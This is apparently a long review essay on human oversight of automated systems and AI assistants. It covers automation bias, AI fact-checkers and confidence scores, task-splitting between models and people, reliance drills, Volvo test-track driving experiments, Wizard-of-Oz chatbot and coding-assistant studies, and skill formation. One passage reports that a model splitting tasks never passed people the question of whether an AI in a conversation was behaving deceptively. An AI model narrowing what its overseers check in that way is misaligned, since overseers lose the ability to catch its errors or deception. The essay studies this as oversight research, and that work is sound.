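Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, because students who knew exactly what to guard against still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But a short briefing reduced commission errors by a third, so it is still useful to a designer.

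Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, recommends making users feel accountable for their own decisions, teaching them how the system reasons, and showing them the probability of each output. But when Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable, whichever group they were in, did check the automation more and make fewer errors. The feeling may have made them careful, but it is at least as likely that being careful made them feel accountable, in which case an employer could not produce the same result by issuing a policy.

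Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research by Buçinca and others as evidence that this can reduce overreliance. It addresses inattention directly, since people have to look at the problem to give their own answer. But it also slows them down, so a radiologist who reads every mammogram unaided before seeing the AI's opinion loses much of the time the AI was meant to save.

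Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed already ask participants to answer before they see the advice. If this remedy works, those studies understate how much people would rely on an assistant that shows its answer from the start.

### Assistants that make their own mistakes

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried changing the advice instead of the user. They asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers didn't plant any errors. They already had high-quality human judgements of every sentence, so they knew when the fact-checker was wrong.

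Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and an unaided person 75.1%. But on 280 sentences where its confidence was low, its accuracy was only 60.5%, and people did better without it. The researchers concentrated on these sentences because a human check could be most useful there, and they showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output.

The group that saw everything except the confidence score scored 86% on the low-confidence sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. On sentences that it had misjudged, they did significantly worse than unaided people. A group that saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and 64.0% where it was wrong, the latter slightly above the 61.5% of unaided people. Showing people just the search results and quotations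 was the only form of assistance that significantly improved accuracy overall.

With the quotations, people had to reach their own verdict instead of agreeing with one they were given. A group that saw a verdict and its confidence score, but no evidence, also relied on the verdict too much, even though the score was low for all of these sentences. The effect was only just statistically significant, and the study made many comparisons, so it does not show that confidence scores are harmful. It is still a reason to test Dratsch's suggestion about probabilities before adopting it.

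In a later round, after the same pool of people had had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with its confidence score now made people less accurate than they were alone. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore make overseers less accurate once they are experienced, which a single-session study would not reveal.

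*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of problems, including long documents, specialist science questions and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On the questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

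People gained 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and 5.3 on questions it had got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. They tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, which is a little strong, because people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong than they would have alone. But an overseer who improves mainly when the assistant is right adds little protection against its errors.

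The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller ones. The model answered the parts it was confident about, passed the rest, about a fifth, to people, and combined the results into a final answer. With this arrangement, the gains no longer depended on whether the model's original answer was right. Xu and colleagues think this is because people did not see the model's answers. However, they also describe showing participants the model's proposed answers to the parts, so the explanation is uncertain.

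Splitting improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by nearly 42 on a set of difficult science questions. The test set had only 122 questions from eight sources, so the exact sizes of these changes mean little. The failure on deception is more informative. Splitting did not help there, apparently because the model divided up the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and never passed along the question of whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. When the model chooses what people should check, they are unlikely to check anything it leaves out.

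People with fallible assistants can still do better overall than people without them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women that compared radiologists using AI with the usual pair of radiologists working without it. The radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the pairs, and raised no more false alarms.

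Dratsch's radiologists and those in the Swedish trial could have had exactly the same weakness. Planted errors show what people do once the assistant has failed, while a trial measures the combined effect of the assistant's successes and failures at the rates at which they really happen. Some of the cancers missed in the trial may well have been ones that a radiologist working alone would have found, but missed because the AI raised no concern. If so, the AI's help with other cancers more than made up for them, as it did for Skitka's students. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system mainly needs the trial's results. If it buys the system and wants to reduce the remaining misses, it also needs to know how its staff behave when the AI is wrong.

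In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose that organisations put mistakes into the AI-generated advice used at work and check whether the person using it recognises them. Their worked example is medical. The proposal has no results yet, but Parasuraman's experiment gives some reason to think that drills could also make people more vigilant. People in that experiment watched more carefully when the automation's reliability kept changing, and occasional planted errors might have a similar effect without making the real system any worse.

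A hospital drill would need a reliable way to withdraw the false advice before anyone used it to treat a patient. Staff would also soon learn that drills happen and might check advice more carefully, which would be good for the hospital but make the measured error rate harder to interpret. Someone would also have to write mistakes as convincing as the assistant's own, which gets harder as the assistant improves.

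## Hidden drivers and the supervision of a nearly perfect car

Dratsch's radiologists had an adviser that often made mistakes. A very good assistant is hard to supervise for a different reason, because it works well for so long that people stop expecting a mistake. Researchers at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg recreated that situation with a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. The driver made no mistakes for half an hour, then kept the car heading towards an object in the road.

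*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in total. The crash figures come from 76 of them. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later used video of those 76 drivers to time their actions.

### Half an hour without a mistake

The car in *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) was a Volvo XC90 with a second steering wheel and set of pedals in front of the middle back seat, where the participant could not see them. The wizard drove from there, while the participant sat in the driver's seat and supervised what seemed to be an automated system. A researcher also sat in the back.

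The hidden human driver probably made the car seem more dependable than a real system would have. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people trust a system less, and steer more often themselves, when it wanders within its lane. A skilled hidden driver gives them few such signs of the system's limits.

All the participants worked for Volvo, but none developed automated driving or worked as test drivers. Sixteen received written instructions and the other 60 had classroom training. The researchers told everyone to watch the road as they would in normal driving and to intervene whenever necessary. They gave examples of things the system could not handle, including objects in the lane, and explained that the driver could steer or brake at any time.

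The car then followed a robot-controlled vehicle around a rural road at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic, and nobody in the car talked except when the researcher asked for ratings. Drivers who looked away for too long, or too often, saw a message such as "Stay attentive! Look ahead" on the instrument panel. If they ignored it, they got a more insistent one, for example with a sound. These reminders also relied partly on a hidden human, the researcher in the back, who watched the driver on video, timed each glance away from the road and triggered the reminders by hand, following a fixed rule.

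Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and received a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds. The other 46 could keep their hands wherever they liked.

### The object in the lane

After 30 minutes the drivers came over a crest and could see an object in their lane about 200 metres ahead. It was a garbage bag for some drivers and a stationary inflatable dummy car for others. The vehicle in front soon hid the object again, then swerved out of the lane, revealing it about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning.

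Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object, and all 21 were looking at it. According to a summary of the results in Streubel (2020), *Wizard of Oz design for testing automated driving on public roads*, all 21 had visibly reacted with surprise, but none braked, nearly half never steered, and a third never put a hand on the wheel.

This was an omission error. Skitka's students had apparently not looked at the gauges, but these drivers had the problem in full view.

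The crashes were spread fairly evenly across the conditions:

| Object | Hands required on the wheel | Hands free |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 5 of 15 crashed | 3 of 15 crashed |
| Garbage bag | 4 of 15 crashed | 9 of 31 crashed |
| Both | 9 of 30 (30%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |

### How much 76 drivers can establish

The overall crash rate was 27.6%, but another 76 drivers would probably have had a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result.

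Suppose that a share *p* of all similar drivers would crash in this event. In repeated groups of 76, the observed share would vary around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/76), and would fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. The interval contains every value of *p* for which 0.276 falls within that distance. Its ends are the two solutions of

|0.276 − *p*| = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/76),

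which are 0.188 and 0.386. The underlying rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

That range is wide, but it still supports two conclusions. Even at the lower end, nearly one driver in five would hit the object, which is far too many for a carmaker that relies on the driver as its safety backup. Even at the upper end, most drivers would avoid it, so it would be wrong to conclude that people cannot supervise a reliable car at all.

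Comparisons between the conditions are much less certain. Three crashes among 15 drivers give an interval of 7% to 45% for the crash rate, so the lowest figure in the table could easily be due to luck. The crash rate was four percentage points higher with hands required on the wheel than without, but the 95% interval for that difference is 17 points lower to 25 points higher. Even if the requirement prevents a substantial number of crashes, this experiment might not have detected the effect.

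The interval reflects only chance variation in which drivers took part. It doesn't account for the possibility that Volvo employees trust a Volvo more than other people do, or that everyone behaves differently on a test track. It also describes only the risk of a crash once the event has happened. To estimate crashes per million kilometres, a carmaker would also need to know how often a vehicle ahead swerves away from something its system cannot detect.

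### Hands, reminders and trust

When drivers start steering is a more sensitive test of the hands-on-wheel rule than whether they crash. Among the 60 drivers with classroom training, those who had to hold the wheel started steering a median of 1.31 seconds before they reached the object, compared with 1.58 seconds for the others. The difference could easily be chance, but if holding the wheel had made people much quicker to react, the first group should have steered earlier than the second.

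This matters to regulators because European rules at the time required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues limit their finding to objects straight ahead. If a system suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel may counteract it by reflex. They also cite a study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers coped better with a car drifting out of its lane under a rule that anyone who ignored reminders to watch the road had to hold the wheel.

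According to Victor and colleagues, the attention reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes. All 76 drivers were subject to the reminders, so we cannot tell from the results whether there would have been more crashes without them. The instructions about the system's limits also failed to prevent the crashes, and their effect is unknown for the same reason.

Trust was the factor most clearly linked to crashing. After the event, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the automation to handle it. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 of them as high-trust and 26 as low-trust, with four in between. All 21 who crashed were in the high-trust group. Low-trust drivers started steering 1.91 seconds before reaching the object and high-trust drivers 1.10 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at that speed.

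However, the drivers gave these ratings after they knew how the event had ended. A driver who had just hit a garbage bag without touching the wheel might conclude that they had trusted the car, while one who had steered around it might conclude that they hadn't relied on the automation. If drivers adjusted their memories to fit what they did, the connection would look stronger than it was. The researchers treat the connection as an association rather than a cause.

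### Expectation or attention

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers did not understand that they needed to act, and that looking at the danger was not enough. They recommended that carmakers either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car needs an active driver.

The drivers' later accounts support this. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 20 of the 21 drivers who crashed (95%) had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them that it might not. They also report that 77% had realised too late that they needed to act, or had not realised it at all.

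As printed, 74% of the drivers who avoided the object "did expect or were uncertain about an intervention" by the automation. A "not" is probably missing, since the sentence is meant to contrast them with the drivers who crashed. If the wording is correct, many drivers who steered to safety had the same expectation as those who crashed.

The video evidence does not depend on anyone's memory. High-trust and low-trust drivers first looked surprised at about the same time, between seven and eight seconds before reaching the object. But among those whose hands were off the wheel, low-trust drivers took hold of it 2.40 seconds before reaching the object, and high-trust drivers only 1.23 seconds before. This is what one would expect if both groups had noticed something and the high-trust group was waiting for the car to deal with it.

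Two earlier experiments that Pipkorn and colleagues cite had similar results. Körber, Baseler and Bengler changed how much people trusted the system by introducing it in different ways, and higher trust led to more collisions. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues studied drivers using adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for the vehicle ahead, and made it fail without warning. These drivers braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake for them.

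But expectation cannot fully explain the crashes, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. These 25 tended to look surprised earlier than those who crashed. The difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.028; they required 0.01), but it suggests that some of the drivers who crashed were slower to notice that anything was wrong.

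The drivers who crashed had also been watching the road less. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) studied the whole drive for 54 participants in the same set of experiments. They found three behaviours before the event that were associated with crashing: looking at the road ahead relatively little, concentrating the gaze narrowly on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to attention reminders. Looking at the road relatively little was the most common, and Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of those who crashed did so. Just before the crest, where the object first came into view, the drivers who later crashed had their eyes on the road about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the others.

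So the researchers' conclusion describes the final seconds well, but looking still mattered earlier in the drive. Perhaps people who expected the car to handle the situation paid less attention, and so took longer to understand what was happening when it didn't. In that case, reminding them to look would address their inattention but not the expectation that caused it. But some people may have lost track of the situation simply because they found half an hour behind the same vehicle dull.

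A collision with the garbage bag is weaker evidence of overreliance than a collision with the stationary car. Seven of the eight drivers who hit the car tried to steer around it, but too late, while most of the 13 who hit the bag seem never to have steered. The bag is smaller, and drivers took about two seconds longer to react to it with surprise. They may also have thought it harmless, and some people would deliberately drive over a bag rather than swerve. The crash rates for the two objects were almost identical, though, so leaving out the bag would hardly change the overall rate.

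### Would they have crashed anyway?

None of the 76 drivers met the object while driving the car themselves. As Pipkorn explains, a group driving manually shows whether crashes are due to the automation or to an event that is too difficult. Fifty-five drivers avoided the object, so it was avoidable, but we don't know how many manual drivers would have hit it. If 2% would have, the automation would be responsible for nearly all of the crashes, but if 20% would have, the automation might have made little difference.

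The comparison would also involve following distance as well as reaction times. The automation kept a constant distance from the vehicle ahead, so drivers had three seconds when that vehicle swerved. A person driving manually might have noticed something at the crest and dropped back.

Judging by other studies, automation probably accounted for a good part of the crashes. In a driving simulator, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual driving with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers supervising the automation responded to hazards later and with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard became urgent.

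A second experiment at the Gothenburg track did include manual driving, but the task was different. Pipkorn had 17 people drive through a simulated roadworks zone three times: once after driving manually, once after a short period of automation and once after a longer period of up to about 14 minutes. They did not have to supervise the system. Five or six seconds before the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed the cones, it asked them to take over. Nobody hit a cone, and *Automation aftereffects* reports that drivers began to steer at least as early after automation as in manual driving.

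The request to take over most likely explains the difference, but the roadworks may also have been easier to deal with than an object three seconds away. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) came closer to a direct comparison by using the same kind of event as the first experiments, in which a vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane. The automation asked drivers to take over either 18 or nine seconds before they would have collided, and none of these drivers crashed.

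A request for help both corrects the driver's belief that the car will cope and gets the attention of a driver who has stopped watching, so its success fits either explanation of the crashes. It also works only if the system detects that it needs help, which the car in the first experiments did not do.

### The person in the back seat

The drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, but some may really have expected a person to intervene. They were on a closed track, in a study run by their employer, Volvo, with a safety driver behind them, and could reasonably have assumed that the company would not let its staff have an accident.

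Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the track was artificial and argue that more realism would be hard to achieve without endangering people. That is true, but they could have asked participants what they thought the person in the back was for. If a participant who crashed had answered "to stop us hitting anything", that would have been a reason to discount the crash.

Accidents suggest that the problem also occurs on ordinary roads. Pipkorn and colleagues cite US National Transportation Safety Board investigations of crashes in which drivers had gone for long periods without holding the wheel. The cars had real driver assistance and no second driver in the back who could take over. A crash rate cannot be calculated from accident reports, because they leave out the drivers who intervened in time.

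Each participant also met only one failure, which makes sense because a second would have been less of a surprise. But this means the results can't show whether about a quarter of drivers would crash almost every time and the rest almost never, or whether every driver would crash in about a quarter of such events, depending on what they were thinking about. Training or screening could help in the first case, but in the second even a driver who had passed the test would be an unreliable backup. Tivesten and colleagues could partly predict crashes from the preceding half hour, but a driver's behaviour on one afternoon may reflect a temporary state as much as a lasting habit.

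### Taking back control in real traffic

Researchers cannot safely stage a near-collision on a public road, so Streubel recommends test tracks for critical events. Hidden-driver studies on roads have mostly examined what happens when the car prompts a person to take over.

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) studied 30 Volvo employees on a busy ring road in Gothenburg. The wizard's head and shoulders were visible from the front, so the researchers told the participants that this person was supervising the automation and would intervene only if needed. The participants did not have to supervise it themselves and could bring a phone or a magazine. Four times, after four to six minutes of automated driving, they received a tone and a message that the autopilot was ending. They had six seconds to switch it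 off by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel.

Participants looked at the road ahead 41% of the time during automated driving, compared with 75% during manual driving. Their longest glance away lasted about five minutes in automated driving and 3.6 seconds in manual driving. The researchers had told them they could look away during automated driving, so this was not overreliance.

The request at first drew people's eyes away from the road. One second after it, only 8% of gazes were on the road, because most people had turned to the instrument panel, which showed the message and a shrinking countdown bar. Over the full six seconds, 34% of gazes were on the road, a lower share than before the request. The share took about 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving, and practice over the four requests made no significant difference.

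A driver can thus be in control of the car before they have taken in what is around it. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues), every participant switched the automation off within ten seconds. Someone who measured only that time would conclude the handover had gone well.

Unlike the first track experiments, this study included a manual comparison, but it was imperfect because participants drove the manual laps alone and had a researcher and the wizard with them for the automated ones. Having company may have changed how they behaved, and seeing a backup driver may have made them more comfortable looking away. How quickly their eyes moved to the instrument panel is harder to explain this way, because the display required them to look there.

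### When the car does act

The Volvo experiments tested whether people would step in when the automation failed. An overseer can also make things worse by stepping in when the automation is right. *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) investigated this in Virginia with a modified Ford. The 36 participants first spent about two hours on public roads, switching between manual driving and two levels of automation simulated by a wizard in the back seat. At the higher level, they did not need to watch the road.

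The researchers then took them to a test track, where the vehicle ahead revealed a cardboard box in the lane. This time the car avoided the box with moderate force, either braking to a stop or swerving around it. Of the 34 people with usable video, only two intervened, both safely. In simulator studies that Britten and colleagues cite, between 16% and more than half of drivers interrupted comparable manoeuvres.

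About a third of the drivers reached for the steering wheel, so the abstract's claim that drivers did not prepare to intervene is too strong. These drivers seem to have watched to see whether the car would handle the situation, and let it continue when it did.

Many of the Volvo drivers probably also waited for the car to act, with a worse result. Waiting is the right response only if the car is about to brake, and for the first second or so the driver cannot tell whether it is. In Virginia the manoeuvre began when the box was still 78 metres away, about four seconds at that speed, so the wait was short. In Gothenburg the object came into full view at about 60 metres, and the car did nothing to avoid it.

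The two experiments also differ in that the Virginia participants did not have to supervise and knew that the person behind them could take control in an emergency. Their restraint may therefore have been due as much to the backup driver as to the automation.

### What drivers expect before they get in

If expectations cause the problem, a clearer display might correct them. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, tried this on a public highway near Gothenburg with 16 drivers, none of whom worked in the car industry. The study used two systems in the same car. One was Pilot Assist, Volvo's production system, which the driver has to supervise. The other, which a wizard simulated, was more advanced and let the driver disengage until it asked them to take over.

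Before setting off, the drivers received detailed explanations of both systems and of who was responsible for what. They thought aloud as they drove. Halfway through, the researchers switched between a simple display and one they had designed to make the driver's responsibilities more explicit.

Drivers made mistakes with both displays. They failed to do things they should have done, did things they should not have, and lost track of which system was in control. Novakazi and colleagues traced many of these errors to ideas about automated cars that the drivers already had. The study had too few drivers to establish that the better display made no difference, and it did not include a staged emergency like the one on the test track. But it extends the Volvo finding to people outside the company and to a system that customers can buy. These drivers had also heard what the car could not do, and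 some still drove according to their earlier beliefs.

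## People playing chat, programming and data-analysis assistants

Drivers in Novakazi's research already had ideas about automated cars, but participants know little about a simulated chatbot beyond its description, so researchers can shape what they expect from it. Studies of simulated chat, programming and data-analysis assistants have mostly used this freedom to learn what people like in a capable assistant and whether they would keep using it. We learn much less about oversight from them because the hidden humans playing the assistants generally tried to give correct answers.

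### A travel agent described as a toddler

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether a chatbot's description changes what people think of it. They wanted results that would still hold as AI models improved, so they had people play the chatbot. Five customer-support professionals, hired on the freelancing site Upwork, helped participants plan a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. The professionals searched a database of hotels and flights, listed every match and kept their tone neutral. If a question went beyond the database, they replied that they did not have the information.

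Before the chat, four groups of participants each read a different sentence saying what the bot was "modeled after". The researchers based the descriptions on a social psychology theory that people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. A "trained professional travel assistant" suggested both qualities, while an "inexperienced teenager" suggested neither. A "shrewd travel executive" sounded competent but cold, and a "toddler" sounded warm but incompetent. A fifth group read no description.

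The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, and the wizards never knew which one a participant had read. A wizard who knew that the assistant had been described as a toddler might have explained more, or made less effort. An analysis of the chats found no significant differences between the groups in the kinds of words people used, so the descriptions probably changed how people judged the service rather than the service itself.

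| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Low-competence descriptions | High-competence descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to continue using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Willingness to try it, among 80 other people who only read a description | 1.50 | 2.95 |

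People liked the bot more if they had expected less of it. Expected warmth had a smaller effect. Participants who expected a warm bot wrote more, chatted for about four minutes longer and were more willing to cooperate, but were not significantly more willing to continue using it.

Khadpe and colleagues explain the effect of competence as a contrast between expectation and experience. They say people forgive a bot they expected little from and are disappointed by one they expected a lot from. The usability ratings support only part of this explanation. They rose after the chat in both groups, by 1.61 points for the low-competence descriptions and 0.48 for the high-competence ones. "Disappointed" is therefore too strong, because the bot exceeded even the second group's expectations on this measure.

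A follow-up tested five warm descriptions of increasing competence, and only "toddler" stood out in people's willingness to continue. The other four, from "middle schooler" to "trained professional", did not differ significantly from one another. A slightly modest description may therefore not be enough to produce the effect, but each group had only about 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

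The last row of the table poses a problem for designers, because the descriptions that pleased users most would have attracted the fewest people. Khadpe and colleagues suggest advertising the assistant as competent, then lowering expectations once the conversation starts.

These findings all concern preference. The wizards planted no errors, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone checked a booking. Someone who thinks the AI is like a toddler might check its choice of hotel carefully, or might be too charmed to check. The same design could settle this if the wizards occasionally offered a hotel that broke one of the participant's requirements. Because the wizards would still not know how the AI had been described to each participant, any difference between descriptions in how many people booked the wrong hotel would be due to their expectations. Experiments with a sham AI, which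 gives no real help, isolate expectation in a similar way.

It is also uncertain whether the preference has held with better models, as the researchers hoped it would. The wizards' human-level ability surprised participants because of what they expected from AI in 2020. Someone who now uses a language model every day might find the same service ordinary and the toddler description absurd.

### Questions for a hidden programmer

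*A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (Eberhart, Bansal and McMillan, 2021) examined what programmers ask an assistant while learning an unfamiliar API, the set of functions through which one program uses another's code. Thirty programmers had 90 minutes for a series of tasks. Half worked with a library for secure network connections, and half with one for making games. They could send questions to "Apiza", supposedly an advanced AI, but could not open the library's documentation.

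None of the six wizards had used either library before the study, though the paper calls them experts. One of them, the first author, had worked through the tasks beforehand, and the other five had up to 30 minutes to look around. All six had the internet and a tool for searching the documentation. The capability gap therefore came largely from the programmers not having the documentation. Withholding it is an easy way to make an assistant more knowledgeable than its user, but it also removes the user's best means of checking the answers.

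About 80% of what the programmers wrote was a request for information or a suggestion. Most often, in over 40% of their utterances, they asked how to do something, such as play a sound. They also asked what a particular function did, what type of value it returned, which functions were related and for an example. Some typed keywords as if into a search engine, and one asked about the weather. Others expected Apiza to remember code from an earlier message and reason about it.

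The programmers were impressed by how well Apiza understood them, rating this around 4 out of 5, but they rated its speed about 2.8. Many also disliked working without the documentation, and five broke the rules by searching online for information about the library. Only three of the 14 programmers who submitted code for the networking library completed the third of its five tasks. The study had no comparison group using ordinary documentation, so we can't tell whether Apiza helped.

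Apiza also made unplanned mistakes. Some programmers complained of incorrect answers, but the researchers labelled each message by its purpose and subject, not its accuracy. In one exchange, a programmer asked whether `ssh_session` was a pointer type, which holds a memory address, and the wizard said no. The programmer objected that Apiza had earlier said the function that creates a session returns a pointer. The wizard replied that the function returns a pointer to an `ssh_session`.

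The programmer seems to have been right, although Eberhart and colleagues present this exchange as the wizard clearing up the programmer's confusion. The declaration the wizard had quoted gives the function's return type as `ssh_session`, so if the function returns a pointer, `ssh_session` must be a pointer type. Here an overseer noticed a contradiction, questioned it and received a confident wrong answer. If the researchers had marked every answer as right or wrong, they could have counted how often this happened and examined what the programmers did next.

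Eberhart and colleagues also suggest that the difference between how people talk to machines and to each other may shrink as assistants become more intelligent and familiar, which would reduce the need to deceive participants.

That is plausible for the wording of questions, though they did not test it. It is less convincing for oversight, because people may phrase questions to a colleague and a program the same way but check the answers differently. In the Dundee experiments, people who knew about the human operator rated the same system higher. Before giving up the deception, a researcher studying oversight would need to show that people who know about the human operator catch as many errors as people who don't.

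The deception may be getting harder to maintain. Khadpe and colleagues excluded 13 people from their main experiment who suspected they were talking to a human, mostly because of a typing mistake or a slow reply. People used to language models that answer within seconds would presumably suspect a human sooner.

### Suggestions beside an unfinished analysis

Apiza waited for questions, but *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) simulated an assistant that volunteered advice. Its 13 participants had rated their own programming and statistics skills at 4 out of 5 or higher. Each spent about 75 minutes investigating whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In an earlier project, 29 teams had analysed the same data in different ways, so the researchers knew many of the reasonable analysis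 choices.

The wizard was in another room but could see the analyst's screen and hear them speak. The wizard's suggestions appeared in a panel beside the analyst's work. Some came from a set of 32 written in advance, and the wizard produced others with ChatGPT, sometimes correcting its output before sending it.

Most of the suggestions concerned planning. They covered earlier research, data preparation, variables that might affect red cards, ways to measure skin tone, the choice of statistical model and the meaning of the results. Some were more general, such as a suggestion to consider other explanations for a pattern. The wizard also helped with execution by supplying code for steps the analyst had already decided to take.

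Analysts saw an average of 12 suggestions each, about ten of them on planning. Of the 91 planning suggestions that they could have built into their analysis, they used 47, or 52%. If an analyst ignored many suggestions of one kind, the wizard offered fewer of them, which would have raised this percentage.

Timing mattered more than the kind of suggestion. Analysts busy with one step often ignored advice about another, and nine of the 13 said suggestions they found unhelpful would have been useful at a different moment. They were more receptive to suggestions that strayed only slightly from what they were doing. One analyst, working on statistical models, followed a suggestion to calculate players' ages from their birthdays, and said it would otherwise have occurred to him much later, if at all.

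Eight analysts also welcomed suggestions that matched what they already planned to do, and one felt reassured when the assistant reached the same conclusion as she had. Such agreement is a poor check if the analyst and the assistant share a mistake. Responses varied with expertise. A professor found explanations of his results too basic, while three analysts ignored methods they did not know and two others tried to understand them but remained confused.

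One analyst illustrated the risk to oversight when she said the assistant had made her a "clicking machine" rather than an analytical thinker, and called "autopilot" a welcome option. She found one statistical suggestion very convincing but admitted she did not know enough to tell whether it was misleading her. Another analyst distrusted a suggested variable and checked every line of its code.

Twelve of the 13 analysts said the assistant raised ideas they had not considered, as Gu and colleagues had hoped. But even when the assistant's suggestions aren't wrong, an analyst who accepts the first sensible one may never develop the idea they would have had alone. If thousands of analysts used the same assistant, their analyses might also become more alike, and a weakness in a popular method would be harder to discover. A comparison group working without suggestions would have shown whether the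 13 explored more alternatives or just different ones.

The study does not show how often analysts relied on bad advice. The wizard tried to give good advice, and Gu and colleagues did not assess the quality of the finished analyses, partly because such questions often have several defensible answers. The 47 accepted suggestions therefore measure only uptake. To measure overreliance, the researchers could have planted suggestions that nearly all statisticians would reject, such as code that silently dropped half the players.

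### Real assistants that write the code

By 2026 researchers could study much of this without a wizard. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment similar to the Apiza study. They gave 52 people with programming experience up to 35 minutes for two tasks in Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task.

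As in 2021, participants often asked how things worked, making 79 requests for explanations, 51 for code and nine for help with debugging. Apiza's users could get only pieces of an answer, which they had to assemble, but users of the real assistant could ask it to do the whole task, and four of them asked only for code.

The assistant was no longer slow, but it still did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the average scores as 50% for people who had used the assistant and 67% for those who had not. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

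Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
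| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Still, the pattern fits the "clicking machine" remark and appears elsewhere. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores. The gains were concentrated among people who used it to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access. Using an assistant doesn't have to weaken people's skills, but having it do the work seems riskier than asking it for explanations.

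*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested memory more directly. Students with AI scored higher on a coding assessment, but immediately afterwards only 48% could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those without AI. Remembering a line is different from understanding the program, and students can reread their code, but those who barely remember it have more to work out when it fails.

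These results concern the skills an overseer needs, but they do not show whether people caught the assistant's errors. Shen and Tamkin's assistant could solve both tasks correctly, so it may have made few errors.

Gu's analysts disagreed about how much initiative an assistant should take, and one proposed a "lazy mode" alongside a mode in which it stayed quiet until called. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and can run commands on the user's computer. Their results suggest that the analysts' disagreement reflected real differences between people rather than the small sample. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, compared with 2% for differences between kinds of work.

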